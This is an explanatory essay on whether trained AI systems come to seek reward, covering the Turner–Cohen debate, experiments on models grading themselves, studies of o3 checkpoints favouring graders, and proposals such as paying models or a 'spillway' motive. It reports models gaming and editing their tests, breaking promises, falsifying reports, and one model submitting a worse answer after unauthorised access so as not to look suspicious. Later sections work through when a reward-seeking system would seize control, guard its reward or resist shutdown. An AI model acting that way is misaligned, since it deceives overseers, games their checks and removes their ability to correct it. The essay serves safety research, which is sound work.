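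This reply shows that selection alone can't establish that an agent will seek reward. Reward-seeking may still be likely, because training favours it as much as the alternatives.

Turner accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, since it maximises reward by definition, but he doesn't think training produces anything like AIXI. He also thinks that many people care about reward to some extent. He guesses that most people who weren't very hungry would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. That choice looks like reward optimisation under his definition, although he doubts that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing. He expects intelligent agents to have similar but secondary desires for reward.

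### The case for reward-seeking

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Their agent has to learn its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent has to work out what pleased them. It may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can prove this wrong.

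In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the problem with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1, showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. As with the warehouse robot and its register, the agent can't tell at first whether its reward depends on the state of the world or on what the camera sees. If it holds a card with a 1 on it up to the camera, it will get a high reward, which only the second hypothesis predicts.

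Cohen also replied to Turner directly, asking listeners to imagine an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar video games. It can't know in advance whether a new game rewards collecting coins or avoiding them, so it has to watch the score. An agent that succeeds this way treats the score as evidence of what it should do, and Cohen says this amounts to trying to maximise the score. He also finds it hard to believe that a system could get far more reward than any person could without trying to.

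He thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading because evolution is slow and can test a change only on real lives. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training program with a good model of the world could simulate such a situation and adjust the agent before it arose.

Cohen's argument depends on several premises:

- The agent forms hypotheses about what its reward depends on and tests them.
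- It doesn't regard "reward depends on the camera" as a far more complicated idea than "reward depends on the world".
- It is able to interfere with the camera, or with whatever else delivers its reward.

Cohen accepts that narrow training can make the second premise false. A chess program might be so biased towards the idea that reward comes from winning that it never considers another explanation. He would say this program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say it just wants to win. He regards these as two descriptions of the same thing, so part of his disagreement with Turner is about words.

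The rest of the disagreement is about the first premise. Cohen's agent investigates the source of its reward because it already wants more reward, and Turner doubts that training usually creates this desire. The example of the unfamiliar games is meant to show how training could create it. But an agent could also use the score only to learn how things are going, as a doctor uses a thermometer, without caring about the score for its own sake.

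In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors argue that humanity would probably not survive a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

### Conditions that favour each outcome

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) points out that the rival predictions have the same justification, which is that a system with the predicted motive would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sorts such motives into three families. Fitness-seekers want the influence that comes from being the system developers deploy, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward. Schemers want that influence as a means to something else. Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that together produce equally successful behaviour, as Turner's robot might have. Since training favours all three, which one it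 produces must depend on other conditions.

Whether an agent comes to want reward depends partly on what it tries during training. Textbook theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but only if they take every possibility into account. Turner observes that a person who learned this way would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a very rewarding drug. Real agents leave most possibilities untried, and training can't reinforce an action that never occurs. If a robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing its own reward button in each episode, the chance that it ever does so in a million episodes is about 0.1 per cent. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

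That is hard to arrange for a language model whose tests have unknown loopholes. Qwen3-4B, for example, rarely gamed its tests before training, but did so often enough that training made the behavior common.

The result also depends on what the agent knows about its training. A network trained from scratch has no concept of reward, so at first training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Turner asks why such an agent would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. A language model, however, has learned about graders, rewards and AI training from text before it receives its first reward. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since said that this prior knowledge makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

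Training on varied tasks probably favours reward-seeking too. If an agent has to solve mazes, write sonnets and repair programs, training strengthens each special skill only on its own kind of task, but working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. With 100 equally common kinds of task, training could strengthen this general strategy 100 times as often as a skill that helps with only one. Turner raised this possibility himself, but pointed out that wanting reward is only one of the motives that would produce the rewarded behaviour. Following the instructions, for example, is just as general a strategy. The two strategies get the same reward until a grader rewards something that isn't in the instructions, and then training favours following the grader.

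Whether a system aims at reward also depends on its learning algorithm. Turner restricted his essay to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without using a model of the world to compare plans. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. But even an agent that plans may not aim at reward exactly. As *Reward Function Design* explains, such an agent often judges its plans by a learned estimate of reward, because the real reward function gives a value only after the agent has carried out a plan. The estimate tends to be less accurate in unfamiliar situations, which inventive plans are likely to lead to.

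### Models that set their own reward

The simplest experiment on this question gives a model direct control of its reward. Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In one condition, an outside measure of accuracy determined the reward. In a second, the model also graded its own answer, but its grade did not affect the reward. In a third, the model's grade of its own answer was used as the reward.

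The third condition, in which the model's own grade was its reward, produced wireheading. On the summaries, Llama's reward rose to nearly the maximum of 1, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the outside measure was the reward. (For summaries, accuracy means overlap with a reference summary, so even a good one scores well below 1.) Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 even when the grade didn't affect the reward, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On the film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, models rewarded by their own grades inflated them by only about 0.20.

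The results show that a model can learn to wirehead when it has an easy way to do so, but habit is enough to explain them. Both self-grading conditions used the same prompt, so the model could not have learned from its wording that the grade was its reward. A high grade is easy to write, and each time the model wrote one, training made it more likely to write another, whether or not it knew about reward or wanted it.

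Mistral kept getting about 75 per cent of its sums right while inflating its grades, probably because it could already do much of the arithmetic and training put little pressure on it to stop. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may instead treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up. That doesn't fit the design, because the grade was the whole reward and a correct answer earned nothing extra.

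### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can separate a habit from a goal by changing what a model believes about its reward and checking whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. The paper came from a joint project between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

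The researchers trained beliefs about the grader's preferences into the model, because a model given those preferences in the prompt might disbelieve them or suspect a test. When they tried stating the preferences in GPT-5.5's prompt, in at least one case it treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code the users' way. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, from a fictional world in which the belief was true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no examples of AI behavior to imitate.

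The beliefs concerned coding style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The researchers first tried changing beliefs about one authority at a time, but the models assumed that other authorities would agree. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must too. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught the models that two authorities disagreed, and trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs.

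| | Grader prefers | Users prefer |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | Double quotation marks | Single quotation marks |
| Second copy | Single quotation marks | Double quotation marks |

The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = share of programs with double marks, first copy − share with double marks, second copy

Suppose the first copy uses double marks in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model with a fixed habit would have a gap of zero, and a model that put users first would have a negative gap.

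To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. That is plausible, but some doubt remains about how well the method would recognise a model that puts users first.

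They then applied the method to four *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training, in this case from a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three matters of style, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, while preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

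In a test of honesty, two copies of the model each had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty |
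|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were roughly twice as high when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing as when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. At the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high, mainly because the belief about honesty made broken promises much less common. The belief about finishing changed little, since the late checkpoint had broken its promise at a similar rate before reading any documents, presumably because it already assumed that only finishing counted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

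Redwood Research also supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the files containing their tests. Højmark and colleagues gave each model and its original version a choice between two equivalent ways of building a list. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the test-editing version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to do so had apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general.

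A simple habit can't explain these results, because the models changed their behaviour to suit a grader they had only read about. Other explanations remain. A model could have a general habit of working out how someone will mark its work and acting accordingly. It could want to pass whatever check it faces without caring about the reward that follows. It could also satisfy the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training that would change it. Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means.

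The rise during training is better established than the level at any one checkpoint. If the documents made one authority more believable than another, that could distort every measurement, but it would affect early and late checkpoints in much the same way. The rise might also occur because later checkpoints are better at absorbing or recalling the documents, but the researchers considered this and other explanations and found none adequate. Even so, the trend comes from one training run of one model, measured mostly on short tasks.

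### Reasoning about graders

Some models write about their graders while they work. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints did so in 30 to 32 per cent of cases. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence about its motives, since "getting a high score" can be a loose way of saying "doing the task well". Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5 that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic's researchers found an internal pattern that represented the grader. When they suppressed it during training tasks, the model behaved differently and received less reward, so the pattern contributed to the behaviour that training rewarded. The result doesn't show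 whether the model wanted the grader's approval or only used information about the grader to complete its tasks.

In another case from Anthropic, a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model seems to have been considering how a checker would react, since a fixed habit of copying answers wouldn't lead it to submit a worse one. But it could have done so to get a reward, pass the test or avoid trouble.

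### Misconduct beyond the tests

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which had learned to game their tests went on to other kinds of misconduct, including when there was no test to pass.

Neither a narrow habit of gaming tests nor a goal of passing them can explain this. A goal of getting reward could explain misconduct that the model expected to be rewarded, but not misconduct from which it expected to gain nothing. Another possibility is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to act like the kind of system that breaks rules.

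Inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to game its tests during training, lends some support to this last explanation. According to Højmark and colleagues, it can partly prevent the harmful effects. If reward taught a model to want reward regardless of the instructions, permission should make little difference. But permission also removes the conflict between the instructions and the grader, so the model no longer practises putting the grader first. The benefit is therefore compatible with a milder form of reward-seeking, in which the model learns to put the grader first only when training repeatedly makes it choose between the two.

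### Approval or reward

The clearest test of whether an agent has reward as its goal is the case in the last row of the table at the start of this section, where the agent can get reward without passing its tests. The models that graded themselves had this option, but there is no sign that they knew what the grade did. The o3 checkpoints knew about their grader, but in the experiments they could get the reward only by doing what they believed the grader preferred.

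Evidence from outside the laboratory is also inconclusive. METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An agent might study a scorer either to pass the test or to get reward, so this finding fits both goals.

For developers of current coding agents, the difference may hardly matter, since an agent with either goal would game its tests. It would matter more for a system that could access the mechanism that produces its reward. An agent that wants only to pass its tests has no reason to tamper with that mechanism once it has passed them, whereas an agent that wants reward might ignore the tests and take control of the mechanism. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that very similar behaviour in training can lead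 to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. It adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. A system that leaves training with a mixture of habits and weak goals might settle on one of them after enough reflection.

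## What a superintelligence that wanted only reward would do

If training did produce a superintelligence that wanted only reward, it would presumably take control of its own reward when it could, as the simulated agents on square boards did. Some people expect that it would then keep its reward at the maximum and ignore the world, while others expect that it would take over the world so that nobody could ever lower its reward.

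### The Lebowski theorem

The reassuring prediction began as a joke on Twitter in April 2018, when the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function" (reproduced in Handelman, 2018, *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*). He called this the "Lebowski theorem", after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Jason Kottke's blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* contrasts this with Bostrom's warning about an AI that turns the Earth, and then much of space, into paperclip factories.

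There is a serious argument that an AI that wanted only reward would lose interest in the world before it became dangerous. Suppose it gets one point for each paperclip it makes. Covering the planet with factories would take years, and people would resist, while writing an enormous number into the paperclip counter might take a second. The AI could also bribe an engineer to change its code, or feed its sensors a film of paperclips. A machine able to defeat humanity could surely do one of these things, and would probably have done it long before it could defeat anybody.

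The agents that Aslanides and Majha and colleagues tested seem to support this, since they did nothing useful after reaching the tile that rewrote their rewards. But nothing on those boards could take the reward away, so the agents had no need to defend it.

Bach's claim also covers only systems that want reward. An AI that wants actual paperclips gains nothing from a false count, so the claim doesn't apply to Bostrom's example.

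The word "harder" is also a problem because an agent that maximises reward, unlike a person, avoids effort only if the effort reduces its reward. It would choose a plan worth 1,001 points over one worth 1,000, even if the first took a million times as much work. Bach is probably right that a reward-seeker would sooner hack its counter than build factories. But it could both hack the counter and defend it, which may bring more reward than hacking alone.

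### Leaving the reward hackable

If a dangerous system would rather hack its reward than do harm, an easily hacked reward might work as a safeguard. A system that broke loose from its makers would set its reward to the maximum and stop. It would also have no reason to become more intelligent, so training might stall before it produced a superintelligence. If so, research on making AI uninterested in tampering with its reward could be dangerous, because partial success would remove the safeguard before anybody knew how to give a system good goals.

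Developers are unlikely to let AI systems keep hacking their own reward, even if doing so keeps those systems harmless. A warehouse robot that hacks its reward moves no boxes, so its makers would have a commercial reason to switch it off, close the loophole and train another, whatever safety researchers advised. Each repair would remove the easiest remaining hack, and the first system whose hack lasted might be one that could stop its makers from undoing it.

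Before setting its reward to the maximum, the system might also write a separate program to guard its hardware, so that it no longer had to do so itself. If the original system then broke down, the program might go on protecting a circuit board that no longer worked.

The system would have a reason not to hack its fears along with its reward, even if it could. Rewriting its forecasts so that it felt certain nobody would ever switch it off would take much less effort than conquering anybody. But it would judge this change by its current forecasts, and would therefore expect a false sense of safety to leave the danger in place and make it slower to respond.

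The valve could work on a system that cares only about the present moment. A system might, for example, value the current in a certain wire because that current rose whenever reward arrived during training. If it cares about the distant future, its best plan is to gather as much energy as possible and feed it through the wire for as long as it can. A system that cares only about the next second may instead send a surge through the wire and burn itself out.

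### The arithmetic of protection

The alarming prediction depends on four premises:

1. The system cares about its total reward over a long time.
2. Resources can make its stream of reward longer, larger or more certain.
3. People could switch it off or correct its reward.
4. It is able to stop them.

Suppose the system has already set its reward to the maximum, which is 1 unit a year, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that people switch it off for good. If it collects each year's reward before running that year's risk, it can expect a total of

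1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / 0.01 = 100 units

If the system cuts the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, it can expect 1,000 units. Its counter reads 1 in both cases, so it still has a great deal to gain from protection after the reading reaches its maximum. Cutting the risk by another factor of ten would bring the total to 10,000.

An attempt to seize control might fail, however. Suppose that success would lower the yearly risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent, while failure would leave the system with nothing. Without discounting, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 100/1,000, or 10 per cent. With a yearly discount factor γ and a yearly risk h, the expected total is

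1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

and the required chance of success rises as γ falls.

| Yearly discount factor γ | Expected reward at 1% risk | Expected reward at 0.1% risk | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 99.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Never worthwhile |

At γ = 0.9, even perfect safety would be worth only 10 units, so the system already has most of the reward it could get and would need to be very confident before risking it. Discounting therefore restrains a system that might lose a fight much more than one that is 99.9 per cent sure of winning. The more confident system would make the attempt at every discount factor in the table except 0.

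The same reasoning applies to many goals besides reward. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to survive so it can pursue that goal, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing the goal.

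The arithmetic above doesn't assume that a superintelligence craves power. Bostrom makes a similar point with tax returns, which most people file to avoid trouble, without any drive to file them. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, thinks that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, the wish to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence. That is a good objection to stories about machines that crave power, but it doesn't apply to this arithmetic.

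### A fortress around the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne take the argument furthest. Their agent can hold a card up to the camera that reads its reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that instead glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. It compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that the reward doesn't impair the agent's thinking, so the agent could still plan well enough to get rid of anyone who might remove the photograph.

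In The Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter argue that because the number can't go above 1, the agent would keep trying to make it more certain that the camera will see a 1 for ever. More energy can always reduce the danger from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling people, so the agent would compete with humanity for every joule of usable energy on Earth. If it won, people would have no energy left to grow food.

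The premises about hypotheses and cameras that Cohen set out in answer to Turner are not enough to show that the agent will interfere with its reward. The 2022 paper also assumes that the agent sensibly weighs what it could gain and lose by learning, and that it would lose little by trying out the card. The argument that this leads to catastrophe further assumes that an agent could gain that much power and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a direct contest. The article in The Conversation states these last two assumptions as well.

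The weakest step in the argument is from "more energy always helps" to "the agent will take all of it". The next joule may help very little, and taking it may provoke people who would otherwise have left the agent alone. A reward-seeker of moderate ability might do best by keeping quiet, doing its job and guarding its camera with whatever it could get without a fight. The step is much stronger for an agent that nobody can threaten, because it loses nothing by taking another joule and so has reason to take it for even a tiny benefit.

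The fourth premise, about the system's ability to stop people, therefore matters more than the exact amount the system would gain. Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments might ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people. They also warn armed forces against using such an agent as a weapon, because a weapon has to be controllable as well as destructive.

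### Rewards with and without a ceiling

If the reward had no upper limit, instead of being fixed at 1 a year, the system could use matter to increase its reward as well as to guard it. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined an AI whose goal is a reward button that users press when the AI pleases them. It might tile the solar system with ever-larger stored totals of its reward. A memory of n bits can hold whole numbers up to 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra bit roughly doubles the largest total it can record, and an agent with this kind of goal would always have a use for more matter.

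Designers could avoid this by capping the reward for each step, as in Cohen and Hutter's example. The system would then gain nothing from a bigger memory, but it could still gain from a longer and safer life.

Even a limit on lifetime reward might not make a system safe, because the system may not be certain that it has reached the limit. If it knew it had collected 100 units and could never earn another, it would have no future reward to protect. The reading group's summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the example of an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can always do a little better by checking again than by stopping. Bostrom calls the result *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal, at people's expense. A system that had wireheaded could likewise build better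 and better instruments to confirm that its reward was at the maximum.

Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it has ten paperclips, and that another check would make it 99.99 per cent sure. If success scores 1, the check raises the agent's expected score by 0.0009. The agent will therefore check again, unless the designers deduct more than that, say 0.001, for each check. One member of the reading group suggested letting the agent stop once it was about 90 or 95 per cent certain, and also limiting its computing time, energy and working area. The certainty threshold removes the need for endless checking but doesn't by itself rule out extravagant plans, because an agent that needs only 95 per cent certainty may be indifferent between counting the paperclips once and seizing a continent to do the counting.

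### A goal that ends with the episode

A system may care only about its reward for the present task, or *episode*. If an episode lasts a day and the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a shutdown during the episode is about 1 in 36,500. Taking over the world to remove that risk would be worthwhile only if the system were more than 99.997 per cent sure of succeeding before the episode ended.

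In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen uses a dog to explain the difference. A dog that plans ahead will follow its trainer into a room because treats may come later. In theory, a trainer could teach tricks to a dog that cared only about the next treat, but that dog wouldn't go anywhere to improve its chances of getting more. Cohen describes ordinary supervised learning, in which a program is right or wrong about one label at a time, as something like an extremely short-sighted form of reinforcement learning.

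A system that cares only about near-term reward can still have an incentive to tamper. Suppose honest work on a hard task would earn it a reward of 0.3. It estimates that if it attacks the computer that marks its work, it has a 50 per cent chance of getting 1 and will otherwise get nothing. The attack has the higher expected reward, 0.5, so the system attacks. It could do a great deal of damage within hours, even without any long-term plans.

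Steep discounting has a similar effect, and designers may build in more of it than they realise, because they normally apply the discount factor at each step rather than each year. With γ = 0.99 and one step a second, a reward ten minutes away counts for about a quarter of 1 per cent of its full value. A takeover that took a month would be almost worthless to such a system, and a tiny loss of reward in the next minute would be enough to deter it. But the same agent would be little use for a job that took a month, and developers increasingly want agents that can do long jobs. If they treat a year's work as one episode, the agent will again have most of the reasons to guard its reward.

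With a discount factor of γ = 0, the system is indifferent to everything after its next reward, including whether anyone switches it off. It has no reason to protect its future, so its makers can't influence it by promising or threatening anything later than the next step.

### Paying the system to cooperate

Some recent proposals accept that AI systems may want reward and suggest giving it to them, though they mainly concern systems closer to today's than to a superintelligence. Redwood Research reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to game their tests because this raises their scores.

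Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares the desire for reward to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but it does little harm when people can easily get food. Almost anyone would probably steal if it were the only way to eat. An AI that wants a high score is also easy to satisfy, because its developers can give it one. If they refuse, and punish it whenever they catch it cheating, they may only train it to cheat in ways they can't see.

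Under the proposal, the AI gets nearly the maximum reward for every task, unless the developers catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. To find the right payment, they offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, for example, a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They adjust the payment until the AI is indifferent between the two. An AI that wanted nothing else would then try to seize control only if

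chance of success > 0.99 × its confidence that the developers will keep paying

An AI that fully trusted the developers would need more than a 99 per cent chance of success. If it thought they were only 50 per cent likely to keep their word, a chance of just under 50 per cent would be enough. Developers who often deceive their models in tests may therefore have trouble using this method when they need it.

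They would also have to find out what the AI wants. Alex Mallen, who made the proposal, tried a rough version on Claude Opus 4.6, offering donations, money or praise for answering a question about the Stamp Act. The model generally denied having such preferences. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it refused to choose. Its denials could be honest, or it could have thought such preferences were unwelcome.

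Giving an AI the reward it wants may also let more dangerous motives guide its behaviour. Mallen imagines an AI whose motives are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious and hostile. Once the AI has its reward, the hostile motives could have most of the influence over what it does, although the fear of losing the reward would still restrain it. A fully rewarded AI might also try less hard. For example, it could give up on a program after its tenth failed attempt because it has little reward left to gain.

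Mallen doesn't claim that the method would control a system vastly more powerful than humanity. A superintelligence that was 99.9 per cent sure of winning would pass the threshold even if it trusted the developers completely. And if it cared about its reward over thousands of years, they couldn't credibly promise to keep providing it for that long. The method is more promising for getting honest work from earlier systems, including work on how to build safer ones.

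Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from April 2026, proposes teaching the AI a desire for reward that developers can satisfy. The name comes from the channel that carries floodwater safely past a dam. If training rewards some cheating anyway, the developers want it to strengthen a harmless wish to score well on the current task instead of a wish for power. After training, they tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. The wish to score well should then stop affecting its behaviour, leaving its other motives to guide it.

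This resembles the safety valve, except that the valve is meant to make the system stop, while here the developers want it to keep working after it has its reward. They also try to define the score so that the system has no register to guard. Redwood Research compares this score to the pride of a student who knows her essay has everything the teacher was looking for, and who stays proud even if the teacher writes down the wrong grade. A system that wanted a score in this sense would gain nothing by overwriting a number or defending it.

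The design relies on the system believing its developers when they say its score is already at the maximum, and on some good motives surviving training alongside the wish to score well. Redwood Research warns that the method could make cheating more common in training, and that a system with a single desire for a high score might scheme better than one with a collection of bad habits.

### Securing the replayed level

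A mind that wants one experience repeated for ever has the same reasons as a reward-seeker to secure its supply. Yudkowsky's civilisation needs computers, power and protection from anyone who might turn the game off. Its members may spend all their time on one level and have machines defend the power stations. We cannot infer how much the civilisation will do to keep the game running from the simplicity of what it wants.

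A civilisation that replays one level for ever may have more reason to expand than a wirehead with a capped reward. A reward-seeker with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1 unit a year can never expect a discounted total of more than 10 units, however many stars it controls. But if the civilisation values the number of plays, each new star adds as much as the last, because twice as many computers allow twice as many players. In this respect the civilisation is closer to Yudkowsky's AI, which stores ever-larger totals. The civilisation's members enjoy the level, though, whereas a stored total might be a number that nobody experiences.

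Some versions of the civilisation would be much easier to live with. If it wanted only one player to enjoy the level at a time, a single well-protected computer would meet most of its needs. If each player cared only about the play in progress, none would have a reason to conquer anything to secure the next play. People might also be able to keep peace with the civilisation by guaranteeing it a few power stations, as long as it couldn't easily take the rest.
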